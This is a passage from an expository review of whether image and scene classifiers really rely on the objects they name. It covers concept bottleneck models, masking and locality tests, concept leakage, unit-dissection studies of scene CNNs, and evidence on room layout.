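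SUN397 is closer to the bedroom example because its 397 classes are kinds of scene. The gain there was at most half a point. With seven cut-outs per picture, every way of combining them was less accurate than using the whole image alone, scoring between 68.9 and 74.3 per cent. Many of these scenes, such as deserts and mountains, have few objects to cut out.

A concept computed from a cut-out can't depend on anything outside it. But OCB also keeps the whole-image concepts, so the carpet and the light can still raise the score for "bed". When OCB combines scores by taking a maximum or a sum, the combined score no longer shows whether it came from a cut-out or the whole image. Listing all the descriptions separately preserves this information, but it lowered the best COCOLogic score to 66.3 per cent.

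### Hiding the named part

A more direct test is to hide the object and see whether the concept's value changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's *local region* as the smallest part of an image that is enough to determine the concept, such as the bowl for "bowl". A model respects *locality* if it predicts each concept from its local region alone.

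They measured two averages:

- *Relevant masking* is the change in a concept's predicted value, between 0 and 1, after blacking out its own region.
- *Irrelevant masking* is the change in the same value after blacking out the region of an unrelated concept that doesn't overlap with it.

If a model finds bowls by looking at bowls, the first number should be large and the second close to zero. On COCO, the concepts were ten kinds of object, and the researchers blacked out their bounding boxes. In the bird images, they blacked out the area around a body part, except for pixels closer to another part.

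| Model | Birds, named part hidden | Birds, other part hidden | COCO, named object hidden | COCO, other object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

*Label-free* models get their concepts from language and vision models instead of human annotators. A *concept embedding model* (CEM) represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number, and ProbCBM adds a measure of uncertainty to that vector.

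For birds, the model's predictions hardly depended on which part the researchers hid. In their example, the model predicted the same tail colour after they blacked out the tail. Even large masks rarely changed confident predictions about tails. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers the tail's colour from the head or body. Replacing the hidden pixels with average values instead of black gave similar results.

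The tail may still contribute when it is visible. If the head and the tail each provide enough evidence on its own, hiding either one changes little. But the score sheet would list a white tail whether or not the photograph showed one, so a reader could not tell whether it did.

On COCO, the standard model responded about 1.5 times as strongly when the researchers hid the named object as when they hid something else, so hiding something else still produced about two thirds of the effect. COCO is the better test for rooms because its concepts are whole objects that annotators marked in each picture.

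Raman and colleagues see CEM and ProbCBM as partial improvements. On COCO, ProbCBM responds three times as strongly to the named object as to another one, but the response is only 0.024, so an object can disappear from the picture while its predicted value barely changes. The formula averages over all concepts, so absent objects may pull these figures down, but they would not explain why CEM and ProbCBM respond so much less than the standard model on the same images.

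Saralajew and colleagues found a similar problem when they blurred body parts instead of blacking them out. Blurring the relevant part lowered CEM's concept values by 0.034 on average, and blurring a random area lowered them by half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, even though the concept values meant to explain the prediction hardly changed.

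### Pixels that should not matter

Certain heads and tails occur together in birds, so using one can help a model predict the other. Raman and colleagues also tested networks on images without such correlations. They drew up to eight shapes in fixed positions, each independently chosen to be a triangle or a square. The concepts were statements such as "the shape on the left is a square". The shape on the right gives no information about whether that statement is true, and every network learned to predict all the concepts perfectly.

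A search procedure then altered the pixels outside a concept's local region to change its prediction as much as possible:

largest change = max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

Here x′ can be any image that matches x inside the region for concept j. The change averaged at least 0.4 for every network, and more than 0.9 for those with seven layers. Changing only the background could therefore switch the output from "square" to "not a square". Depth seemed to matter more than the number of parameters or receptive field size, although the pattern did not hold for a simpler type of network. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on altered images all failed to solve the problem without lowering accuracy.

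Like the crafted noise used on ProtoPNet, this search gives weaker evidence about ordinary pictures. It could completely reverse the seven-layer network's predictions, but hiding another shape changed them by only 0.052, compared with 0.500 for hiding the named shape. On ordinary images of shapes, the network's predictions depended mostly on the named shape. CEM was more resistant to the search but did worse on masking, where the corresponding changes were 0.380 and 0.355.

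### One concept standing in for another

Raman and colleagues also prove that a concept predictor can be accurate without looking at its object. Suppose the network already predicts some concepts perfectly, and there are s clues among them about another concept, such as "pillow". Each clue is a known concept taking a certain value, for example "bed" being present. If each clue applies to at least a share β of the images, and is right about the pillow with a probability of at least 1 − α when it applies, then some predictor can use the clues alone and have an error of at most

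α + (1 − β)ˢ

The predictor in the proof checks the clues in order, uses the first one that applies, and predicts no pillow if none does. With five clues that each apply to half of the images and are right 95 per cent of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8 per cent.

The proof multiplies probabilities as if the clues were independent. Five clues that always occur together give no more information than one, and the bound can then fail. The theorem also shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. But training rewards correct answers, so it does little to teach a network what pillows look like if the network already gets "pillow" right from the bed and the curtains.

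Restricting each concept to a small patch doesn't stop a network from using the wrong part of the object. Saralajew and colleagues trained a network in which every concept value comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and checked whether the patch lay near the body part that the concept names. With species-wide labels, the patch was near the right part for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The network was using the head, which is the most distinctive part of many birds, to predict the colour of other parts. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts. Those for tails and legs remained below 10 per cent.

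Training data with more varied combinations of concepts can therefore help. If some pictures show beds without pillows and others show pillows on sofas, a bed becomes a poor clue that a pillow is present. Raman and colleagues varied the share of concept combinations in the training data from 25 to 100 per cent. They then measured the largest difference between predictions for pairs of real images with the same true value for a concept. Predictions became more consistent as the number of combinations increased, and with half of the combinations the difference fell to 0.06 for the eight-shape images and 0.14 for birds and COCO. But removing combinations also removed training images, so some of the benefit may have come from having more data.

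An experiment by Koh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and then swapped the backgrounds in the test images. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test birds, and a joint concept bottleneck model misclassified 48.2 per cent. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds, which made the background less useful for predicting it. This is the best evidence that naming concepts can make a network rely more on the object, though the model still got almost half of the birds wrong.

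### Training concepts to depend on their regions

Another approach is to guide which parts of the image the network uses for each concept. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (LCBM) does this without human labels for the concepts. A language model generates the list of concepts, such as "black beak", and the network learns one prototype for each. CLIP compares every patch of a training image with the concept names to indicate which prototypes could belong there. An additional loss then shifts the evidence for each concept towards the patches that resemble its prototype.

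To test whether the model depended on those patches, the researchers blacked out the box around each named part. They compared LCBM with two other label-free models, LfCBM and VLG-CBM.

| Share of the concept score left after deletion | LfCBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 87.2 | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet animals | 93.6 | 98.7 | 88.4 |
| Skin diseases | 80.9 | 88.7 | 65.8 |

The figures are percentages, and lower is better. LCBM improved on both LfCBM and VLG-CBM in every case, yet a bird concept kept almost four fifths of its score after the part it names had disappeared. LCBM's accuracy on birds was 75.2 per cent, between LfCBM's 73.2 and VLG-CBM's 76.5. The researchers also acknowledge that the method inherits CLIP's biases, and that CLIP was not designed to pick out small details.

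Human-drawn regions give a stronger signal. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, train a model called EA-CBM with outlines of the named parts. The model produces a map of evidence for each concept and averages the map to get the concept's value. One loss rewards evidence inside the outline and penalises evidence outside it. Another compares two copies of the image, one with the named part blurred and the other with a different part of similar size blurred. The concept's value should fall in the first copy and stay the same in the second.

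To score the maps, Yan and colleagues centred a 90-by-90-pixel window on the strongest evidence and checked whether the window touched the right part. On birds, it did 98.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 per cent for the best of twelve earlier models. The window covers about a sixth of the image, so evidence just outside the right part still counts as correct. Most of the earlier models were also trained without outlines.

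When EA-CBM was trained without its region losses, its hit rate on birds fell from 98.4 to 17.8 per cent, while its species accuracy barely changed, from 85.9 to 86.2 per cent. Two networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in where their concepts come from, so accuracy can't show whether a model uses the objects it names.

Outlines take a lot of work to draw, but the model needs few of them. Even with concept labels and outlines for only 5 per cent of the training images, it had a higher hit rate than all twelve earlier models on each of six collections. These collections cover parts of objects, animals, buildings and faces, but not the contents of rooms.

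Because EA-CBM uses a transformer, locating the named part does not quite show that the model depends on it. Yan and colleagues therefore also removed the named parts from test images. This lowered the concept values by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations across the six collections, while removing other parts lowered them by at most 0.21. The response to the named part was therefore still weak in at least one collection.

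### Concept leakage

A network's value for a concept can come from the right object and still carry more information than the concept's name suggests, which is called *concept leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In *task leakage*, the value contains more information about the class than the true concept label does. In *inter-concept leakage*, the extra information is about another concept.

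A network can respect locality and still leak. Suppose it looks only at beds and outputs 0.95 for double beds and 0.75 for bunk beds. Both values mean "bed", but the label predictor can learn to treat 0.75 as a sign of a dormitory. A network can also ignore the object it names without leaking. Suppose it outputs 1 for "bowl" when it finds a spoon and 0 otherwise. If bowls and spoons always occur together in the data, its output contains the same information as the true "bowl" label.

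Raman and colleagues found that the two problems can also occur separately in practice. Standard measures of how much extra information concepts carry were nearly the same for shallow and deep networks, although distant pixels misled the deep ones far more easily. Confusingly, the researchers call their measure of those pixels' effect "locality leakage". A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. Raman and colleagues recommend CEM and ProbCBM for locality, but in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) both had about twice the task leakage of a standard concept bottleneck model (0.098 and 0.108, compared with 0.052). Those figures come from a single training run of each model.

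Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. One way to detect it is to predict the class from the true concept labels and again from the network's concept values. If the second works better, the values contain extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images so they carry no information about the picture or its class. A model that can still classify after this training must be getting its information some other way. The same paper found strong leakage in a label-free model, whose label predictor picked up the class from fine differences in the concept values.

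The amount of extra information is large in bird classification. Saralajew and colleagues gave a classifier the annotators' concept labels for each photograph, but not the photograph, and it identified the species 37.5 per cent of the time at best. A standard concept bottleneck model trained on the same kind of labels reached 58.2 per cent, and CEM reached 67.5. The annotations are noisy and record only yes or no, so a model could legitimately beat 37.5 per cent by detecting shades of colour. But a simple classifier that used only CEM's published concept values reached 52.2 per cent. The other 15 points came from the vectors behind those values, which a list of concept scores does not include.

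Much of the information in the concept values seems to come from the wider image. Saralajew and colleagues took a version of the model with no such hidden route and replaced its backbone, which could use the whole image, with one limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels. The accuracy with which species could be predicted from the concept values fell from 72 to 43 per cent. The change of backbone may have altered more than the field of view, so the drop only roughly measures how much the wider image contributed.

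One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before predicting the class, as the *hard* concept bottleneck models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do. The bunk bed's 0.75 then becomes 1. However, on birds with species-wide labels, rounding a standard model's concepts lowered the accuracy obtainable from them only from 69.0 to 68.5 per cent. The 112 yes-or-no answers are more than enough to identify one of 200 species, and a network that recognises the species first can fill in all 112 from the species.

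Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, because a list of concepts is rarely complete and a model confined to an incomplete list has to be inaccurate. In one experiment with only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage reached 47.6 per cent accuracy. Another model had 500 unnamed numbers as well as the concepts, and its training also penalised mistakes made after someone had supplied the correct concepts. It reached 73.3 per cent, predicted the concepts about as well and still responded properly to corrections. On average, more than four of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species were the same as in the model without leakage.

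This is a good argument for building such models, and it shows that named concepts can still work despite leakage. But the list of concepts is still not a full account of the decision. The two models differ by almost 26 points of accuracy, and a score sheet with 22 named concepts would leave out whatever the 500 unnamed numbers contributed.

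## Do ordinary scene classifiers recognise scenes by their objects?

An ordinary scene classifier learns from photographs, each with a single label such as "bedroom" or "ski resort". Its designers give it no prototypes or object names, and it produces no scores for them. Even concept bottleneck models, which do learn object names, often infer a concept from its surroundings. There is less reason to expect a network trained without object labels to rely on objects, unless they are the easiest way to tell scenes apart.

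Psychologists have long disagreed about how people recognise scenes. *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, from 2023, describes two kinds of theory. Object-centred theories hold that people recognise a telling object, such as a bed, and infer the scene from it. Scene-centred theories give more weight to global properties such as the spatial layout. Most researchers assume that people use both. In a network, unlike in a person, researchers can switch off single components and see which scene labels it then assigns less accurately.

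### Object detectors from scene labels alone

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, argued that scene classifiers recognise scenes by their objects. They studied a network that had learned 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million photographs. In one experiment, they tested which parts of a picture the network needed, using pictures in which people had outlined everything, including walls and windows. A program deleted the outlined regions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network gave a wrong label.

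The reduced images kept mostly furniture. Those of bedrooms still showed the bed in 87 per cent of cases, a wall in 28 per cent and a window in 21 per cent. Those of bookstores showed a bookcase in 96 per cent, and those of art galleries showed paintings in 81 per cent.

The region containing the bed therefore provides much of the evidence for "bedroom". But a bed fills a large part of most bedroom photographs, and its region also contains folded fabric, soft edges and a wide horizontal shape, any of which the network could be using.

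Zhou and colleagues also examined single *units*. A unit is one channel in a layer, a filter that responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the image. For each unit, paid workers looked at the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly, named what the regions had in common and marked those that did not fit. For about 60 per cent of the units in each layer, more than 75 per cent of the regions fitted the name.

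Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit preferring a different type of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appears in photographs (0.54). This would be expected if the network had learned objects because they help it label scenes.

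The units also responded to fairly small parts of the image. In theory, a unit in this layer can depend on a square 195 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues covered small patches of each image in turn and recorded how much the unit's output changed. The area that affected the output was about 72 pixels wide on average, or roughly a seventh of the theoretical area. This makes it less likely that a "lamp" unit responds to the whole living room. They took these measurements on the images that activated each unit most, so the figure may not hold for weaker responses.

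The other 115 units in the layer did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may be half-trained or may represent textures or parts. They do not rule out that the network combines objects with something else.

### Switching units off

A unit can respond to lamps without affecting the label. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed units from a trained network to find out which ones affect the label. The network was a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene using the 1.8 million photographs in Places365. It gives the right label 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.27 per cent for guessing.

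They first labelled the 512 units of the last convolutional layer, using a segmentation program in place of human workers. For each unit, they marked the positions where its output was in the top 1 per cent across all images. They then compared the marked area with the area that the program assigned to each of 1,825 concepts:

IoU = area in both / area in either

Bau and colleagues name each unit after the concept with which it has the highest intersection over union (IoU), and count it as a match if the IoU is at least 4 per cent. The matches covered 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

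One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of 9 per cent. No photograph in the training set had an "airplane" label, although some had labels such as "airfield" and "hangar". Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, which has categories for airliners and warplanes. A single threshold on the unit's output separated these two categories from the rest with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

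The fixed 1 per cent threshold limits how high these values can go, so 4 or 9 per cent is not as low as it sounds. If airplanes cover 0.1 per cent of all pixels, a unit that marks every airplane perfectly still can't exceed 10 per cent, because nine tenths of its marked area has to lie elsewhere. If walls cover 20 per cent of all pixels, even a unit that marks only walls can't exceed 5 per cent, because it marks just a twentieth of their area. The method therefore favours things of moderate size, and the tally of 51 kinds of object may leave out units that respond to walls, floors or sky.

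To remove a unit, Bau and colleagues set its output to zero without retraining the network. They tested one scene at a time against all the others, giving both sides equal weight, so guessing scores 50 per cent. For "ski resort", they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images, then tested the effects on new images. The four units whose removal reduced accuracy most were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree.

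| Units in the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important removed | 64.0 | – |
| 20 most important removed | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only those 20 kept | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 0.27 |

The figures are percentage accuracy. If the network never labelled any other scene a ski resort, a score of 81.4 per cent would mean that it recognised 63 per cent of the ski resorts, and a score of 53.5 per cent would mean that it recognised only 7 per cent. Removing the 20 units therefore nearly stopped the network from recognising ski resorts but barely affected the other 364 labels.

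The pattern for ski resorts also held on average across all 365 scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points. The units that mattered to many scenes also tended to have the clearest labels.

Bau and colleagues found that the same units were involved when they made the network misclassify images. They altered a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network classified it as a bedroom. The outputs of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees fell, and those of the units for beds, heads and sofas rose. Across 1,000 such images, the units that changed most were those important for recognising the original scene and the false one.

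These experiments show convincingly that each scene label depends on a small set of units. Bau and colleagues also conclude that the network recognises scenes by detecting objects. That conclusion requires the units to be named correctly, which the removal experiment doesn't test, because it ranked units only by the damage their removal caused. A unit that responded to any smooth white area low in the picture would overlap with snow, and removing it would hurt recognition of "ski resort" just as much. Trees have a distinctive texture, so a network that sorted scenes by colour and texture could produce much the same table. The house unit is harder to explain in this way.

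The fooled network makes the units' names seem less reliable. Its "bed" units became active where there was no bed, so the label depended on the units rather than on the actual furniture. However, crafted noise can mislead any detector, and this result provides little evidence of how the units behave on ordinary photographs.

Besides whole objects and texture in the usual sense, a scene classifier could rely on local shape, meaning small contours. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed one kind of visual information at a time in pictures of objects. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.954 on the original pictures, 0.832 without global shape, 0.795 without texture and only 0.276 without local shape. Without local shape, people scored 0.763 and a ResNet-50 with modern training scored 0.618. If scene classifiers behave similarly, a "tree" unit may depend mostly on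 the outlines of twigs and branches.

### Whether a "bus" unit detects buses

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) conclude that there are none. They object that researchers usually look at the images that activate a unit most, which doesn't show how many examples of the object the unit misses or how often it responds to other things.

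They compared several measures on the same units:

- *Precision* is the share of the most strongly activating images that belong to one class. Zhou and colleagues' 75 per cent test is a measure of this kind.
- *Hit rate* is the share of a class's images that activate the unit above a chosen threshold.
- *Informedness* is the hit rate minus the share of all other images that also exceed the threshold. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one.
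- *Class-conditional mean activity selectivity* compares averages. If a unit's mean output is *a* for one class and *b* for all other images, the measure is (a − b) / (a + b).

One unit in AlexNet, a network that had learned the ImageNet categories, looks like a near-perfect detector of monarch butterflies by some measures but not by others. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, and its selectivity by averages was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the images above the threshold with the best informedness (0.82) showed something other than a monarch.

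That last figure reflects the rarity of monarchs more than the quality of the unit, because monarchs made up fewer than one in 500 of the images. Any detector of something rare faces this problem. Suppose a unit responded to 94 per cent of the monarchs and 12 per cent of everything else. Its informedness would be 0.82, which is good, but monarchs would make up little more than 1 per cent of the images above its threshold.

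Gale and colleagues' results for buses are more relevant to scenes because they used a VGG-16 trained on Places365, as Bau and colleagues did. Earlier work had labelled seven of the network's units as bus detectors because their IoU was at least 4 per cent. Gale and colleagues tested these units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses.

| IoU with buses | Buses that activate the unit at all | Other images that do | Mean output, buses | Mean output, others | Buses among the top 100 images |
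|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99.0% | 49.1% | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |
| 15% | 99.0% | 63.9% | 131.9 | 16.1 | 45 |
| 8% | 99.0% | 71.4% | 101.7 | 17.5 | 24 |
| 4% | 93.7% | 22.3% | 54.0 | 5.9 | 8 |

The table shows four of the seven units. Gale and colleagues conclude that the units have some sensitivity to buses but poor specificity. Both conclusions are fair, though the table supports the first more strongly than the paper's title suggests. A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so the best unit's 53 is nearly 180 times chance. Some of the images counted as errors may also contain buses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label and a bus in the background would not count. Even so, a score sheet that listed a bus whenever the best unit was highly active would be wrong almost half the time.

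Gale and colleagues also reply to the removal experiments that a unit may respond to an unknown feature that is somewhat more common in one class than in others, in which case removing the unit would harm that class most. They are right, so removal cannot settle what a unit detects. They also grant that how selective a unit must be to be called an "object detector" is a matter of terminology. A strict standard for single units may be the wrong one for studying how a scene classifier decides, since the network combines 20 or more of them. Several unreliable bus units could together be a good bus detector, and neither Gale and colleagues nor Bau and colleagues tested the units in combination.

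Part of the dispute is about which measure to trust. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 measures with two checks. Randomly deleting half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, should lower a sound measure's score, and so should adding labels that don't belong, which makes the concept too broad. Only five measures, including IoU, passed both checks.

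Judging a unit's name only by the images that activate it most failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. For example, if a unit responds to dogs and cats, the name "animal" gets a full score because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. IoU gives "animal" only 0.5 and "pet" the full score of 1. Zhou and colleagues relied on the most activating images, so their names may be too general, while Bau and colleagues used IoU, a sounder measure. But Oikarinen and colleagues present their checks as a minimum, and a sound measure can still be used with a lenient threshold. The name can also depend on the images used for labelling. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' tests, one unit was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with another.

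### Are toilets harder to learn than bathrooms?

Ramaswamy and colleagues found in 2022 that concepts are often harder to learn than the scenes they explain. This is a different kind of objection to the idea that a network finds the toilet first and then infers the bathroom. Its strength depends on how they measured learning.

Ramaswamy and colleagues use *average precision* as their measure. For "toilet", a program ranks all images by the model's score and, at each image that shows a toilet, calculates what share of the images so far show one. Average precision is the mean of these shares. It is high when the images with toilets are near the top of the ranking, and 100 when they all come first. Rare scenes and concepts get lower values, so the researchers normalised the measure as if each scene and concept appeared in one image out of 365.

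| Scene | Score | Concepts in its explanation, with their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | Toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kitchen | 33.9 | Work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
| Art gallery | 27.4 | Binder 42.6, drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| Water park | 38.3 | Roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

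Of the 50 concepts examined, five for each of ten scenes, 36 scored lower than their scene. The median score was 7.6 for concepts and 37.5 for scenes. Bathrooms and kitchens were the only scenes for which all five concepts scored lower.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, mainly because the concepts had far less training data than the scenes. Places365 has an average of about 4,900 photographs for each kind of scene. The concept labels came from much smaller collections, one with 19,733 photographs in total, and Ramaswamy and colleagues included any concept with more than ten positive examples. A low score for "bathtub" may be partly due to a shortage of labelled bathtubs in the training data.

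The concepts were also learned by a weaker method than the scenes. Their scores come from *linear probes*, weighted sums fitted to the output of an already trained ImageNet network, while all the scene network's layers were trained for its task. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried features from a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference, so the choice of ImageNet features was probably not the main problem. But the probes use only a summary of the whole image from the end of the network. An earlier layer could have detected a small toilet in the corner and contributed to the evidence for "bathroom", and the summary might retain that evidence without showing that there was a toilet.

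Even a fair comparison would not settle the question, because a network can combine several weak clues into a strong one. Suppose a network has five poor detectors, each for a different bathroom fixture. Each detector is active in 60 per cent of bathrooms and 10 per cent of other rooms, independently of the others. If the network labels a room a bathroom whenever at least three detectors are active, it correctly labels 68 per cent of bathrooms and mislabels only 0.9 per cent of other rooms. It therefore recognises bathrooms more reliably than it recognises any single fixture, even though it relies only on the fixture detectors.

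The scores do count against the simpler explanation that the network confidently detects one telling object and infers the scene from it. They may also indicate that the networks' categories are narrower than the words used to describe them. Paintings were among the things Zhou and colleagues' network most needed to recognise art galleries, yet "painting" scored only 10.5 here. The networks were different, but one that responded to large framed rectangles on a bare wall would produce both results, since most paintings in other photographs don't hang that way.

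### The shape of the room

Layout contributes a good deal to scene recognition, which weakens the case that classifiers recognise scenes by their objects. *Locally-Supervised Deep Hybrid Model for Scene Recognition* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared two kinds of information in one type of network. Its convolutional layers keep a grid of local features. The later, fully connected layers compress the grid into a single vector, which preserves the overall arrangement of the picture but loses fine detail.

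The local features did better on bakeries, which the compressed features tended to confuse with delis, because the two have similar layouts and differ in what is on the shelves. The compressed features did better on church interiors, where the layout is distinctive. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the five lowest-scoring photographs of each kind. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the layout or the objects.

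Their accuracy figures give firmer support for using both. On the 67 kinds of indoor scene that Quattoni and Torralba collected, a classifier with only local features from AlexNet scored 65.7 per cent. Guo and colleagues had encoded these features without their positions, so the classifier could hardly use the layout. Adding the compressed features from the same type of network raised the score to 73.2 per cent. Some of this gain may not come from layout, because the compressed features also contain some information about objects.

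Three-dimensional scans make it easier to separate the types of object in a room from the room's geometry. *Indoor Scene Recognition in 3D* (Huang, Usvyatsov and Schindler, 2020) classified scans of rooms, each a cloud of points in space. One classifier received only the share of points that belonged to each type of object, and another received only the points' positions.

| Information about the room | Accuracy |
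|---|---|
| Colours only | 57.1 |
| Predicted object types, no positions | 82.8 |
| True object types, no positions | 85.0 |
| Positions only, best network | 87.8 |
| Positions and colours, with object types as an extra training task | 90.3 |

The figures are percentages for 500 scans. Networks given either source alone do almost as well as networks given both. The two sources overlap, however. The object types include walls and floors, so their shares give some information about the size and shape of the room. The positions include those of the points on a bed, so a network can recognise the bed by its shape without being given the word "bed". Still, the networks scored over 75 per cent with only 128 points for a whole room, too few to show most furniture clearly.

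Huang and colleagues then deleted the points of one object type at a time from the test scans. Accuracy for a type of room changed by only about two percentage points on average. Removing beds markedly lowered accuracy for bedrooms, as expected if the classifier recognises rooms by their objects, but removing bathtubs made no difference to accuracy for bathrooms. Removing walls or floors lowered accuracy for almost every type of room. Part of that loss may occur because walls and floors contain many points, and a scan without them looks unlike anything in the training data.

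These networks worked on scans, not photographs, but a result for photographs supports the same conclusion. *Scene Recognition with Prototype-agnostic Scene Layout* (2019) compared several ways of choosing the regions from which to classify indoor scenes. Regions from an object detector gave the worst results, possibly because the detector found mainly common objects and missed the structure of the room. Networks trained on scenes selected larger regions than networks trained on objects.

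The last layers of a network may not represent objects separately from their settings. *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* (2023) tested four convolutional networks on pictures of animals and landscapes. In the last layers, the vector for each animal was close to the vectors for the scenes where that animal usually appears. A late unit that responds to beds may therefore also respond to bedrooms, and switching it off would then remove evidence of both.

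### Transformers and vision-language models

The experiments on scene units used convolutional networks from 2014 to 2020. Research from 2025 and 2026 instead uses vision transformers and *vision-language models*, which pass the output of an image network to a language model and answer in words. This newer research covers descriptions, questions about position and artificial patterns rather than scene labels, so it provides only indirect evidence about scene classifiers.

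Some of the evidence suggests that these models treat a picture as a collection of things. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled the tokens, the vectors that represent squares of an image, before the language model received them. Performance hardly changed, though it should have dropped a lot if the models relied on the order of the tokens to work out the layout. The paper describes the models as treating an image mostly as a "bag-of-tokens".

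Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found, in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, that the image network itself encodes where objects are and spreads this information over many tokens, including background tokens. Strengthening this signal across all the tokens corrected some of the models' mistakes about which object was where. If each token already carries layout information, shuffling the tokens doesn't remove it. The shuffling result would then show that the models make little use of token order, but not that they ignore layout.

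Other work finds that the signal for spatial structure is weak in some layers and models. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) measured how sensitive different layers of transformers are to the global structure of an image. In DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, sensitivity was highest in the middle layers and fell slightly in the last few. It also fell slightly in the deeper layers of CLIP's transformers. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that training image networks to match the overall meaning of a text leaves them poor at representing spatial structure. Such a network could classify a picture as a bedroom with high confidence and still represent the bed's position imprecisely.

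Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) found in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* that 19 vision-language models gave more weight than people do to large and central objects when describing scenes. Their analysis left out background elements such as walls and sky, so it can't show how much objects matter compared with layout.

Cui and colleagues' finding also makes the earlier experiments harder to repeat on transformers, because removing the tokens that cover the bed could leave information about the bed in the tokens that cover the carpet.

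## What can examples of explanations reveal about the method a classifier uses?

A few explained pictures may reveal only which explanation method the researchers applied. A reader who sees "bed, +4.2" under a photograph of a bedroom will suppose that the classifier recognises objects, while one who sees two matching pairs of pillows will suppose that it compares pictures. Most readers see only a few such examples, and never an experiment that removes the classifier's units. Researchers, too, often argue for an explanation method with a handful of examples, as Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) observe in *HIVE*.

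### Object lists fitted to a finished classifier

The "bedroom" explanation with 37 concepts could list only objects and their parts, because Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted it to labels that named nothing else. If the network had compared whole photographs with stored ones, the fit would still have produced a list such as bed +4.2, coffee table −1.5 and sky +1.3. The researchers also controlled the length of the list through a penalty that sets the weights of less useful concepts to zero. By changing its strength, they could produce explanations with as few as 4 concepts or as many as 64.

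How well such a list fits is more informative than its form. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a weighted sum of object and part labels gave the same answer as a scene classifier. For a classifier that only separates indoor from outdoor scenes, six labels reproduced 95.7 per cent of the answers. Sky, tree and building counted towards outdoors, and floor, wall and ceiling towards indoors. When the classifier had to choose among 16 groups of scenes, the labels reproduced only 46.2 per cent. The highest possible figures were 97.7 and 78.0 per cent respectively, found by refitting the network's own last layer to the labelled images. They were below 100 because these images differ from the ones the network had learned from.

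The poor fit for 16 groups suggests that the network used a lot of information that the labels don't cover. The close fit for indoor and outdoor scenes is harder to interpret, because floors, walls and ceilings are as much parts of a scene's layout as they are objects.

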